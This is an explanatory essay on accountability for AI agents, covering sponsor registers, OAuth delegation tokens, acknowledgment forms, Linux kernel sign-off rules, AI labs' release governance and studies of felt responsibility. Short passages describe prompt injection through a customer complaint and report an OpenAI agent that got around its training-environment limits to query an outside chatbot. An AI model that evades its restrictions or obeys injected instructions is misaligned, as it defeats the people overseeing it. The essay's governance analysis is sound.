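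A sponsor's response may not mean much if they have to give too many. According to Simform, Microsoft disclosed that Agent 365's register listed nearly 40 million agents two months after launch, across tens of thousands of companies. That averages hundreds or thousands of agents per company. A sponsor who has to reconfirm 50 agents in an afternoon may, like Chloe, click through them.

Microsoft cites 40 million agents and says 80% of leaders reported that use of agents had risen over the past year, but neither figure measures how many organisations name an owner for every agent. A count of sponsors would also be easy to misread, because Entra fills in many of the names by default. It would be more useful to know how many agents have a sponsor who still works for the organisation and can explain what the agent does. An auditor could estimate this from a sample.

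### Identifying both the person and the agent

A register connects an agent with a person, but does not show who authorised a particular payment. An access token, a short-lived digital pass that the agent presents to another system, can provide part of that evidence. An authorisation server, which checks identities and permissions for the organisation, issues the token and normally signs it so that the receiving system can detect any alteration.

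*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, an identity standards body, describes two separate checks this process requires. The server has to confirm that the software is the agent it appears to be. It also has to identify the user and establish that they meant to delegate these specific permissions to the agent.

OAuth is the most common standard for delegating access online. An extension called OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693) allows one token to identify both an agent and the person whose authority it is using. The "sub" (subject) entry identifies the person, and the "act" (actor) entry identifies the agent. To get such a token, the refund agent sends the server one token that represents Chloe and another that represents itself. If the server's rules allow the agent to act for Chloe, the server returns a new token with Chloe as the subject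 and the refund agent as the actor.

If the server left out the "act" entry, the payments system would receive only Chloe's identity. The standard calls this "impersonation" and uses "delegation" for the version that identifies both parties. South argues that agents should use delegation because, at present, their actions are often indistinguishable from the user's.

Entra has a comparable process called the on-behalf-of flow. The token that Chloe uses to sign in to the agent is not valid for the payments system, so the agent exchanges it for one that is. Chloe remains the subject of the new token. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Entra's Conditional Access policies that target an agent do not apply when it acts on behalf of a user. An administrator who used such a policy to block the refund agent might not realise that it could still act for Chloe.

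The person named in the token may also not be the person who consented. The setup instructions in *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026) allow either the user or an administrator to authorise an agent that acts for signed-in users. An administrator could consent on Chloe's behalf, and every later token would still identify Chloe as the subject.

When an agent acts entirely on its own, Entra makes the agent the subject of the token. Most of the refund agent's payments, such as a $150 refund, would fall into this category because nobody approves them. To trace one of these payments to a person, an investigator would have to use the register or a separate record of who gave the agent standing permission to pay.

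### Passing authority from one agent to another

The chain gets longer when agents delegate to each other. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) describe a chain that runs from a human user through the deployer, a main agent and any agents it delegates to, to the system that carries out the action. They say that every consequential action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge by that person afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three conditions. They reviewed 89 sources and did not test working systems, so the finding is better evidence about what organisations and researchers have documented than about everything in use.

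In a well-designed chain, authority shrinks at each step. Suppose the retailer divides the work so that the refund agent assesses complaints and a separate payment agent sends the money. Chloe may approve any refund up to $2,000. When she approves the television claim, she gives the refund agent authority for one $900 refund. The refund agent then gives the payment agent only the authority to send $900, once, to the card that paid for the television. The payment agent does not need to read the customer's messages, so it gets no access to them. An attacker who took control of the payment agent at that moment could misdirect one payment at most.

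Under RFC 8693, an agent can ask for narrower permissions each time it exchanges a token, but the standard does not require it to. South warns that chains of agents can form without any clear mechanism for narrowing what each one may do. The retailer's staff would have to configure the authorisation server to refuse the payment agent any permissions beyond those needed for the single refund.

The standard provides a way to record the chain by nesting "act" entries, with the current agent on the outside and earlier agents inside. When the payments system decides whether to allow a payment, the outer agent is the only one it may consider. It must treat the earlier agents as information, so their entries can help an investigator but can't be used to stop a payment.

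A limit on each action also may not limit the total. The agent can pay up to $200 without approval, so it could pay the television claim as four refunds of $200 and one of $100, each within its authority. Surapani and colleagues list the lack of limits on combined actions among the main gaps in existing tools. The retailer could reduce the problem by also limiting refunds per order and per day.

### Expiry and revocation

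Ben's permission for the agent to handle refunds and the token for a single payment both need an end date, though the permission might last four months and the token five minutes. If the payments system checks only the token's signature and expiry time, it will keep accepting the token after Ben withdraws permission, until the token expires at most five minutes later.

South notes that some tasks take longer than the first token lasts, so the agent needs a secure way to get another. The server should check that Ben's permission still stands before issuing each new token. Without that check, short expiry times would add little protection.

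Administrators can also disable a single agent or a whole blueprint, or stop agents that act for users from receiving tokens, according to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*. They can combine policies to temporarily stop every agent in the organisation from signing in. If other organisations run agents made from the same blueprint, disabling it may cause those agents to fail too. In November 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a preview that extends just-in-time access to agents, so that an agent can have powerful permissions only while a task requires them.

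### A record of one refund

The table below is an invented record for the $900 refund, now paid through two agents. The entries in quotation marks would come from the token, and the retailer would have to add the others from its register and its approval system.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Pay $900 to the card used for order 5512 |
| Time | 9 November 2026, 15:04:31 |
| Person whose authority the agents used ("sub") | Chloe |
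| Agent that made the payment ("act") | Payment agent |
| Agent that passed on the task (inner "act") | Refund agent |
| System that may accept the token ("aud") | Payments system |
| Permission ("scope") | One refund on order 5512, up to $900 |
| Start and end of the token's life ("iat" and "exp") | 15:04:30 to 15:09:30 |
| Approval | Request 8817: Chloe opened it at 15:03:24 and approved it at 15:04:29 |
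| What the request displayed | The customer's message and order history |
| Standing permission | Delegation 31, from Ben: 1 September to 31 December 2026; Chloe must approve refunds above $200 |
| Sponsor on that date | Ben |

An investigator would start from the payment. The token shows that the payment agent sent the money and the refund agent passed on the task. Both used Chloe's authority, and request 8817 shows that she granted that authority 65 seconds after opening the request. Delegation 31 then shows that the refund agent could make the request because Ben had authorised the arrangement.

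The trail therefore leads to two people. Chloe is responsible for approving this payment, and Ben for approving a process in which the person checking a claim could not see whether the television had come back to the warehouse. If the record ended with Chloe's name, the retailer could easily miss the weakness in the process and blame the loss on one employee's carelessness.

For a $150 refund, the "sub" entry would contain the refund agent and there would be no approval request, so the investigator could reach Ben only through delegation 31 or the sponsor field. The retailer therefore needs to record who the sponsor was on the date of the payment. If it looked up the sponsor a year later, it might find Ben's successor, who had no part in the decision.

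Most Entra systems already hold some of this information. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* describes sign-in logs of when agents authenticated and audit logs of administrative changes, which should show who added a sponsor. Neither is designed to record what Chloe saw before approving a refund. The retailer has to record that itself, and give every entry a shared reference number so that investigators do not have to match separate logs by timestamp.

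### When an agent uses a person's own login

The retailer could avoid most of this work by letting the agents sign in with Chloe's username and password. The payment log would then read "9 November, 15:04:31, Chloe, $900", as it would if Chloe had paid the refund herself.

Because of that entry, Chloe might take the blame for payments that an agent made without asking, or she might blame the agent for a payment she made herself. The log also doesn't show which of the two agents was involved. The agents have all the access that Chloe's account has, not just the authority to pay one refund, and the retailer cannot lock them out without locking Chloe out too.

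Organisations can end up with this arrangement without choosing it. South points out that when agents operate a web browser or desktop as a person would, they bypass the controls built into services' programming interfaces. According to Simform, Microsoft warns that if administrators block every agent identity, teams may turn to less transparent kinds of account. A team with a deadline is more likely to use the approved route if it is quick.

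An agent may also serve several people who have different permissions. In a shared chat channel, one employee might ask it for a customer's history and another might tell it to make a payment. South found no popular protocol that supports agents working for a group in this way. If the retailer ran the agent under one employee's login, the log would record everyone's instructions as that employee's.

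### Authorisation without understanding

Even a complete record can't show whether the person who authorised an action understood it. Chloe may have spent the 65 seconds in her record reading the claim carefully, or doing something else before she clicked. The list of what the request displayed is more useful because it shows that she could not have known about the missing television from the request alone, though it can't show what she read.

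Misunderstandings can also arise before any token is issued. South notes that when someone fills in a form or presses a button in conventional software, their request is clear. An agent often has to infer the limits of its authority from a loosely worded message or a forwarded email chain. If Ben told the refund agent to "clear the backlog by Friday", it might conclude that it should stop asking customers for proof of return. The payments would still have valid tokens, and the record would still trace them to Ben, even though he had not meant to drop that requirement.

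A customer can exploit the same weakness by hiding instructions to the agent in a complaint, an attack known as prompt injection. Surapani and colleagues describe this as untrusted content borrowing the user's authority. They therefore recommend tracking both who delegated the authority for an action and where the content behind it came from. In the refund record, that would mean keeping the customer's original message. Without it, an investigator would not discover that the instruction to pay came from the customer, even if every field were accurate.

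## What people sign when an agent goes live

The delegation record shows that Ben authorised the refund agent until the end of December, but not what he had read before authorising it, which losses he was prepared to tolerate, or whether he planned to review the agent again. An acknowledgment step, in which someone formally accepts stated responsibility before launch, can record all of this, but a form with only a box marked "approved" leaves almost all of it out.

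### Three claims in one signature

A signature at launch often combines three claims: "I have checked this", "I accept the remaining risk" and "I will watch it from now on".

The statement "I have checked this" is about the past, so it is already true or false when Ben signs it. An investigator can compare it with other evidence, such as when Ben opened the test report. Ben needs to know about the agent to make this statement honestly.

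When Ben signs "I accept the remaining risk", he is making a decision. It can't be false the way a factual claim can, but he may make it without the relevant facts or without authority to commit the retailer's money. He doesn't need to have tested anything himself, as long as he has read the findings of someone who did.

"I will watch it from now on" is a promise, and Ben could mean it and still break it. To keep it, he needs time, access to the agent's records and a way to stop the agent. He also needs to say how quickly he will act. In September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents got around the limits on its training environment and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later, but the work stopped only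 after two and a half hours. OpenAI can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but someone still has to give it.

Different people may be best placed to make each claim. Ana can check the agent, Ben can accept the risk, and whoever manages Chloe's shift can watch her workload. If Ben alone signs a form marked "approved", the form doesn't make clear what he was approving. He can later say that he was agreeing to the budget and assumed Ana had checked the agent, and the retailer can say that he vouched for everything.

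The claims also expire at different times. A check covers only the version tested, so it may be out of date as soon as the supplier changes the model. Acceptance of a risk lasts as long as the assumptions behind it hold. A promise to monitor the agent should last until someone else agrees to take over, which is why a sponsor's departure causes so much trouble.

### The other parts of an acknowledgment

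The person who accepts responsibility has to sign in person, which Entra does not require of a sponsor. The record should include Ben's job as well as his name, because his authority comes from the job and he may leave it.

He should sign once the test results are in and while the launch is still easy to stop. At the start of the project he has nothing to read, and by the evening before a launch that the retailer has already advertised, he has little practical freedom to act on the results.

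The acknowledgment should identify the evidence precisely enough for someone else to find it, as in "Ana's report of 27 August" rather than "the test results", which could mean any of several drafts. The acknowledgment should also list what nobody tested. Ben may reasonably approve an agent despite gaps in testing that he knows about, but without the list an investigator cannot tell whether he knew.

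Ben must also be able to refuse. If his only alternative to signing is to hand the form to a colleague who will, his signature shows little more than that somebody told him about the agent. A deployer that wants evidence of a real choice could record who has refused to approve an agent and what happened next. If nobody has ever refused, every agent may have been ready, or people may not have felt free to object.

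Finally, the acknowledgment needs an end date and must state what happens if it proves false. For example, if Ana's report turns out to have omitted half the failures, someone has to suspend the approval and repeat the tests, whether or not anyone deserves blame. The UK's rules for senior managers in finance settle some of these terms, but most deployers have to write their own, which is easier to do fairly before they know who will be affected.

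### What the Linux sign-off certified before AI

The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, has one of the longest-running acknowledgment steps in software. Contributors send changes, called patches, to maintainers, who decide whether to include them. Each contributor adds a "Signed-off-by" line to the patch with a name and email address.

The line refers to the Developer Certificate of Origin, a short text. The Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* traces it to a legal dispute in the early 2000s, when SCO Group alleged that the kernel included its code without permission. The maintainers wanted contributors to state that they had the right to submit their work, and wanted a record of who submitted each patch.

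A contributor who signs off certifies that at least one of three things is true:

- They wrote the contribution, wholly or partly, and have the right to submit it under the file's open-source licence.
- It builds on earlier work that, to the best of their knowledge, has a suitable licence that allows them to submit it.
- Somebody else who made the same certification gave it to them, and they have not changed it.

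Contributors also agree that the project may keep the record, including their personal details, indefinitely. They don't have to specify which of the three applies. The certificate is a one-way statement rather than a contract. It doesn't cover whether the code works, so a contributor could sign off a badly broken patch without certifying anything false.

Signing takes almost no effort. Git, the program developers use to record changes, adds the sign-off line when they type a two-character option. Many projects run a bot that rejects patches without it. The bot can check that the line is present and correctly formatted, but not whether the contributor had the right to submit the code. The sponsor field in Entra has a similar limit.

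### The kernel's rules on AI-assisted code

At a meeting in late 2025, Linux kernel maintainers broadly agreed that a human must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. The resulting policy, *AI Coding Assistants*, accompanied version 7.0 of the kernel in 2026. It bars AI agents from adding Signed-off-by lines, because only humans can legally certify the Developer Certificate of Origin. The human submitter must review all AI-generated code, ensure it complies with the licence, add their own sign-off, and take "full responsibility for the contribution".

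Signing now commits the contributor to more than it did before. The certificate still covers only the right to submit, and the duty to review comes from the policy, so someone reading the sign-off years later would need both documents to know what the contributor had agreed to.

"Full responsibility" is also imprecise. Tom's Hardware's *Linux lays down the law on AI-generated code, says yes to Copilot* interprets the policy as making the submitter legally responsible for bugs and security flaws. The wording supports a narrower reading, because the legal certification concerns origin and the policy does not mention compensation for a faulty patch. The policy describes contributors' duties before submission more clearly than their obligations afterwards.

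Under the version in Linux 7.0, contributors should also add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool, the model version and any specialised analysis programs. The policy's example lists Claude, the model claude-3-opus, and two code-checking programs, Coccinelle and Sparse. Contributors should not list ordinary tools such as editors. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, had doubted that a separate line was necessary and suggested mentioning the tool in the patch's description, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026).

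Keeping the two lines separate is a good design. The sign-off identifies a person who can answer questions, and the Assisted-by line gives reviewers a reason to check the patch more closely. If the tool could appear in the sign-off, a patch might look as though somebody had accepted responsibility when nobody had. A deployer could do the same by barring any agent, including the one that prepared the test report, from completing an acknowledgment form.

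A companion document, the Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, requires contributors to understand everything they submit and be able to defend it, which demands more than looking at the code. It suggests that they describe their prompts, the parts the tool wrote and how they tested the result. Maintainers can then question them. Questioning is a better test than a signature of whether someone has checked the code, because a contributor who only skimmed it will struggle to explain it.

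A later version of *AI Coding Assistants* adds steps for finding and fixing bugs. The AI assistant must try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, test its fix, and state what it could not build or verify. It then leaves the result for a person to review and "must never send anything itself". That person therefore sees the evidence and its gaps before deciding whether to sign. The same document says maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes, so the earlier rule had not stopped people from submitting work they hadn't checked.

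### What the maintainers said about enforcement

It's FOSS reported that Sasha Levin, the maintainer who pushed for a written policy, offered to document the consensus without committing to enforce it. Torvalds called the argument over banning AI tools "pointless posturing", saying that people who submit bad code will not read the rules. In his message introducing the guidelines for tool-generated content, recorded in the *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/generated-content.rst*, Dave Hansen of Intel wrote that they contained no fundamentally new rules.

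The maintainers' one strong power is to decline a patch. They may reject it outright, ask for more testing, give it lower priority than human-written work, or require the contributor to explain it. If the contributor cannot defend the patch, the maintainers can reject it without a detailed review. They can do all of this without proving that the contributor lied when signing.

But the maintainers can use that power well only if they know which patches need closer review. Tom's Hardware describes a patch that Levin himself had submitted to an earlier version, 6.15, without disclosing that an AI model had written all of it. The code worked but made the kernel slower in some respects, and review and testing missed the problem. Torvalds conceded that reviewers had not examined the patch properly, partly because nothing marked it as AI-generated. This is only one patch, and human-written patches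 also slow software down. Still, having a named, experienced person responsible for the patch did not ensure that it was properly reviewed.

Contributors may be unable to know whether some of the claims they sign are true. Red Hat, a company that sells Linux software, warned that developers cannot guarantee the origin of AI-generated code, because the models learned from large amounts of code under restrictive licences. The phrase "to the best of my knowledge" helps contributors who rely on the part of the certificate about earlier work, but the part about code they wrote themselves does not include it. Other projects do not leave the decision to individual contributors. Gentoo, another Linux project, banned AI-generated contributions in 2024, and the operating system NetBSD requires prior written approval from its core developers.

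A patch is much easier to sign for than an agent because it is fixed text. A contributor can read every line, and it won't change on its own after a maintainer accepts it. Ben can review the refund agent's instructions, permissions and test results, but not refunds the agent hasn't yet proposed. The kernel's rules are therefore a good model for recording a check. They are much less useful for accepting risk, which the maintainer does by taking the patch, and almost no use for monitoring what happens afterward.

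### Who approves a release at OpenAI

AI companies have to make all three claims when they release a model. A model is also closer to an agent, because it can behave differently in use than it did in tests.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life cycle into research, staff use and customer release. Before each new stage, the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review, 日本時事新聞 reports. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating the model. Once staff use it for real work, the model can access the internet, internal Slack messages and the company's source code, so OpenAI first tests whether it tries to get around restrictions and whether people can monitor it effectively. Release requires more tests, including some by outsiders for the most capable models, and another review of alerts from staff use.

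The retailer could stage its launch the same way with little extra effort. Ben could first approve an agent that only drafts refunds for staff, then one that pays refunds to a small share of customers, and finally the full service. He would sign three times, with better evidence each time. He would also find it easier to refuse, since he would be choosing between expanding the agent's use and keeping it as it is.

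OpenAI also wants stronger evidence behind each decision. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Aviation and nuclear power use similar documents. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". A safety case would give a signer much better material to read, but someone must still decide whether the argument is good enough.

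The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, the final decision on deployment and on accepting any remaining risk. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, but the leadership appoints its members and can decide without it. The board may reverse a decision. These rules may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework.

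Unlike a single "approved" box, this arrangement separates checking the risk from accepting it. It also makes it hard for the chief executive to blame the advisers, because they cannot approve a release. But the chief executive, who accepts the risk, also runs the business and has strong reasons to release the model. An advisory group that could block a release would be a better safeguard, though it would then share responsibility for the outcome.

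When OpenAI judges a model's risks acceptable under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), it writes down why, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Most acknowledgments lack this feature. The conditions could include a serious incident or further training that materially changes the model's abilities. Every six months, OpenAI decides whether to update its reports on its most capable models. It can skip the update in some cases, for example if it expects to release a more capable model within a month.

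That framework assigns legal compliance to companies, with OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible under California's frontier AI law and OpenAI Ireland Limited under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. A regulator needs to know which company to pursue, but this part would not help an investigator learn what someone thought on the day of release.

### Anthropic's veto points

Anthropic spreads the power to stop a release more widely. Its first policy on severe AI risks, from 2023, committed it to appointing a Responsible Scaling Officer, and later versions kept that commitment until at least early 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3, released in February 2026, put more weight on published reports about risk. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes it as creating veto points for major advances in capability, held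 by the chief science officer, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, also provides for external review of the risk reports. Since April, the Trust has had the power to request a review and to approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. This makes "I have checked this" more credible, because the company cannot choose the reviewers alone.

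Giving several parties a veto makes a reckless release less likely if they are willing to use it, but it also makes the record harder to interpret. If the board doesn't veto a release, it may have studied the evidence and agreed, or it may have relied on the chief executive. Each veto holder would need to sign a separate statement to remove the doubt. Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so the arrangement depends heavily on trust.

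Of these approaches, only the kernel's is designed to put an individual's name on every record. OpenAI's framework identifies the office of chief executive. Anyone can look up who held that office on a given date, but outsiders may not be able to tell whether that person had designated someone else. The vetoes at Anthropic also belong to offices and bodies. A deployer needs to record both the office, to show where the authority came from, and the name of the person to ask.

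Neither company's approval covers the refund agent. OpenAI's governance framework deals with severe harms, such as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident. A laboratory that approves the model underneath Ben's agent has not decided that the agent can safely handle a claim about a television.

### Two acknowledgments for Ben

Suppose the retailer gave Ben a standard form on 31 August, the day before launch:

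> I have reviewed the refund agent and take full responsibility for its use.
>
> Ben, 31 August 2026

He could instead have signed something like this:

> I approve version 1.4 of the refund agent for live use from 1 September to 31 December 2026.
>
> I have read Ana's report of 27 August, which covers tests on 500 past complaints. The agent paid 12 claims that staff had refused. I did not examine individual cases. Nobody tested false claims that goods had come back, and approval requests do not include the warehouse's records.
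>
> I accept that the agent will pay some dishonest claims, up to a total of $6,000 a month. My job allows me to accept up to $10,000.
>
> Every Monday I will check 40 refunds that nobody approved, and count the requests Chloe received. We expect 120 a day. I will pause the agent if she gets more than 150 a day for a week, or if known losses pass $6,000 in a month. Priya has agreed to do this when I am away.
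>
> I was free to refuse, and I can withdraw this approval at any time. It ends early if the model, tools or limits change, or if I change jobs. If I learn that anything here is wrong, I will tell the head of operations that day and pause the agent until we have corrected it.
>
> Ben, head of customer refunds, 31 August 2026

An investigator looking into the $900 refund of 9 November could get very different answers from the two.

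| Question | Standard form | Detailed acknowledgment |
|---|---|---|
| What did Ben check? | "Reviewed" could mean a day's testing or a glance at some slides | He read one report and did not examine individual cases |
| Did he know about the missing warehouse records? | Unclear | Yes |
| Could he accept a $900 loss for the retailer? | Unclear | Yes, if losses that month were still within $6,000 |
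| What had he promised to do after launch? | Nothing specific | Weekly checks, and a pause if losses or requests passed a set limit |
| Was the approval still valid on 9 November? | Apparently, since it has no end date | Only if the model, tools, limits and Ben's job were unchanged |

Under the detailed version, the bad refund for the television does not show that Ben broke his word, because he had accepted that some dishonest claims would succeed, but Chloe's workload might. At the expected 120 requests a day, she would have had four minutes for each. If she had been getting 400 a day for more than a week, Ben should already have paused the agent. The investigator would next ask for his Monday counts. If he had none, he had probably broken his promise to watch the agent, even if everything he wrote about the tests was accurate.

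The detailed version would also show that Ben knew about the missing warehouse records and launched anyway. That is uncomfortable for him, but the wording also protects him. Under the standard form, the retailer could hold him responsible for a fault in the tests that Ana had not reported to him. In the detailed version, he claims only to have read the report.

Some evidence has to come from other records. The retailer's document system could show whether Ben opened the report before signing, and its release records could show which version was running in November. If the supplier had changed the model in October, Ben's approval would have ended, but delegation 31 would have continued until December unless someone had linked it to the approval. The retailer should make the agent's permission to pay depend on a valid acknowledgment, so that the permission ends when the acknowledgment does.

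A detailed acknowledgment takes longer to write, and a cautious signer could add so many exclusions that they commit to nothing. Ben might also copy last quarter's text and change the date. The kernel's single line avoids these problems because it is short and identical for everyone, which suits a project with a constant flow of patches. The refund agent launches once and then spends the retailer's money every day, so half an hour of Ben's time seems reasonable. For an agent that only books meeting rooms, three sentences would be enough if they stated separately what the signer checked, what they accept and what they will watch.

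## Whether signing changes how responsible people feel

Ben's detailed acknowledgment would help an investigator even if writing it had no effect on him. A deployer may hope for more than a record, because people who sign for an agent might feel more responsible for it and so watch it more closely.

No published experiment appears to have compared how responsible people feel if they sign before an AI agent goes live with how responsible others feel if they don't. The related evidence comes from studies of doctors, drone overseers, simulated flights and dice games.

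### The closest test so far

*Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) came closest to testing this. Liu and Wu randomly assigned 105 licensed physicians to four groups and analysed the 96 who passed their attention checks, 24 in each group. Before starting, most of the physicians acknowledged a statement about who was responsible, but a control group saw none. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, then saw ChatGPT's diagnosis and reasoning, and could change their answer if the two diagnoses differed.

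Physicians who acknowledged sole responsibility got 59.6% of their final diagnoses right, compared with 59.2% in the control group. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points worse to 10 points better, so the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. Physicians who acknowledged that they shared responsibility equally with the AI got 49.6% right, though chance could explain the lower accuracy.

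One group did clearly better than the control group, with 71.7% right. Whenever these physicians disagreed with the AI, the system prompted them to verify their diagnosis and take responsibility for it. But according to the trial's protocol, they also saw how confident the AI was. Their better results could have come from the prompt, the extra information or both.

Liu and Wu did not measure felt responsibility, so the statement may have failed to change how responsible the physicians felt, or it may have changed that without affecting their diagnoses. They also repeated the statement during every case, whereas Ben would sign once. The session took about ten minutes and had no follow-up, according to the trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026). The physicians made every final diagnosis themselves,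 while the refund agent makes most of its payments alone. The result still gives deployers reason to doubt that a sentence about "full responsibility" will improve people's work by itself.

### Three predictions about signing

The most hopeful prediction is that signing makes people feel committed. Ben signs voluntarily, under his own name, and knows others can read what he wrote. If he has also spent half an hour reading Ana's report and choosing a limit on losses, he may come to think of the agent as his.

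*Delegated Minds* (Rose, Coors and Weinmann, 2026) offers some indirect support. In the study, 138 people did a writing task, either on their own or with a GPT-based assistant. Those who used the assistant felt that they had less control, had put less of themselves into the text and knew it less well. They also felt less ownership of the text, and in the researchers' analysis this fully accounted for their feeling less responsible. If ownership works the same way for agents, a detailed acknowledgment should make people feel more responsible than a tick-box does, because writing one takes effort and knowledge. But the participants were producing a text, not deploying an agent, and they were not asked to sign for it.

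A less hopeful prediction is that people treat signing as routine. Ben may accept responsibility for the agent much as he accepts the terms of a software update, and feel no more responsible than someone who had signed nothing. This seems most likely with a short form he sees often, or a detailed one he copies from last quarter.

Signing might also make other people feel less responsible. People who share a task each feel less responsible for it, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, describes this effect among co-workers and between people and automated systems. Ben's signature could make it worse because it shows everyone else that the agent is his job. Chloe might approve a doubtful refund more readily because Ben has already vouched for the process.

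More than one of these predictions could be right. Ben might feel committed in September and have forgotten the form by November. Or he might feel more responsible while Chloe feels less. That would leave the retailer worse off, because Chloe sees every large refund and Ben samples only 40 small ones a week. If the retailer questioned only Ben, it would think the signature had worked.

### Having a choice

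If signing creates commitment, it probably matters whether the signer had an alternative. The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues is the best evidence on this, although its participants did not sign anything.

The researchers recruited 280 people online and analysed data from 274, after excluding four who asked them not to use their answers and two who had technical problems. Each person oversaw ten flights by a simulated delivery drone, watching a 40-second video of each. Thirty seconds into the video, an alarm signalled a critical situation, such as strong wind or a broken camera. Ten seconds later, the video disappeared and the person had seven seconds to choose one of six actions displayed on the screen, such as flying higher or landing immediately.

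A simulated AI greyed out the actions it did not recommend, leaving participants one, two, four or all six to choose from, depending on their group. On each of the first nine flights, exactly one action would save the drone, and the AI always left it available. On the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants had a crash to judge. They then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a scale from 1 to 7.

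Faas and colleagues found that people who had only one action to select felt less responsible for a crash than people who had two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood it less well. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among people with two, four and six actions.

People who had picked from two actions felt more responsible for the final crash than people who had only one, even though nobody could have prevented it. They may have believed that the other action would have worked. Either way, the experience of choosing was enough to make them feel responsible without real control over the outcome.

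It is less clear whether people without a choice shifted responsibility to the AI. The paper's abstract says that ratings of the AI's responsibility did not differ between groups, but its results section reports a significant difference between people who had one available action and people who had six. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ.

The finding of no difference between two, four and six actions also calls for some caution. Each group had about 68 people, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly half a standard deviation between two groups, but not a much smaller one. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes another experiment in which people's sense of control kept rising with the number of alternatives. The safest conclusion is that going from one option to two matters most.

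### Better decisions, less responsibility

The people with only one selectable action felt least responsible. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that they were also more accurate and faster than every other group. On the nine flights that counted, the only button they could press was the right one, so a program that pressed it automatically would have done at least as well.

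Although people with one action were accurate, they felt less autonomous than everyone else, and the gap grew as they worked. People with six actions rated their autonomy about 0.45 points higher on the seven-point scale after the first flight and about 0.95 points higher after the fifth. People with one action also found the work less meaningful than people with two or six did. Among those who had a choice, people who felt more autonomous made better decisions, but this is a correlation. Participants learned after each flight whether they had saved the drone, so success may have made them feel autonomous rather than the other way round.

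Restricting people to the agent's recommendation prevents human mistakes, but it also stops them from correcting the agent's. For a deployer, this trade-off depends on how reliable the agent is. The restriction doesn't reduce accuracy if the agent is perfect, but if the agent is wrong 5% of the time, an overseer who can only press "approve" will approve all of its errors and will probably feel less responsible for them too.

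People left with two actions seemed to still feel responsible, but they were not significantly more accurate than people with all six. No group had both the accuracy of the restricted design and the felt responsibility of the others. Faas and colleagues warn that designers could abuse the finding by adding pseudo-choices, which are options that make no practical difference. If Chloe could choose only between "approve" and "approve with a note", she might feel more responsible without being any more able to stop a bad refund.

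The same problem can arise when Ben signs. If refusing only means that a colleague signs instead, his position is close to that of the people with a single action. They could decline it, but then the drone would crash, and they declined in only 22 of about 700 decisions. A signature will probably affect Ben more if he could have withheld it.

That remains an inference, because Faas and colleagues changed what people could do, which a signature alone doesn't. Ben has the same power over the agent after signing as before. The experiment therefore can't show whether acknowledging responsibility adds anything once people have a choice. It also can't show how long the feeling lasts, because participants gave their ratings shortly after a crash, at the end of a session that typically lasted 40 minutes.

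### When the person only presses the button

Chloe can approve or refuse each request, but by the time she sees one, the agent has already read the complaint, looked up the order and proposed a payment. An older experiment on flight automation suggests that this could weaken her sense of agency, the feeling of causing and controlling an outcome.

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, asked 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory to steer a simulated aircraft around other traffic. Each person worked at four levels of automation, in random order:

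- The person chose a new heading, entered it and pressed a button to carry it out.
- The computer chose the heading, and the person entered it and pressed the button.
- The computer chose and entered the heading, and the person only pressed the button.
- The computer did everything while the person watched.

The researchers measured the sense of agency in two ways. After nine trials at each level, they asked people to rate from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. After every trial, they also asked people to estimate the time between the command and a message about whether it had worked. The real delay was 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds. People usually perceive a shorter gap between a voluntary action and its effect than between an involuntary movement and the same effect, so longer estimates suggest a weaker sense of agency.

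With each step towards full automation, people gave lower ratings and longer estimates. The most relevant level for approval requests is the one at which people only pressed the button. They felt less like the cause of the manoeuvre than when they had also entered the heading, even though nothing happened until they pressed. They still felt more like the cause than when they only watched. A final click may therefore preserve some, but not all, of Chloe's sense of agency.

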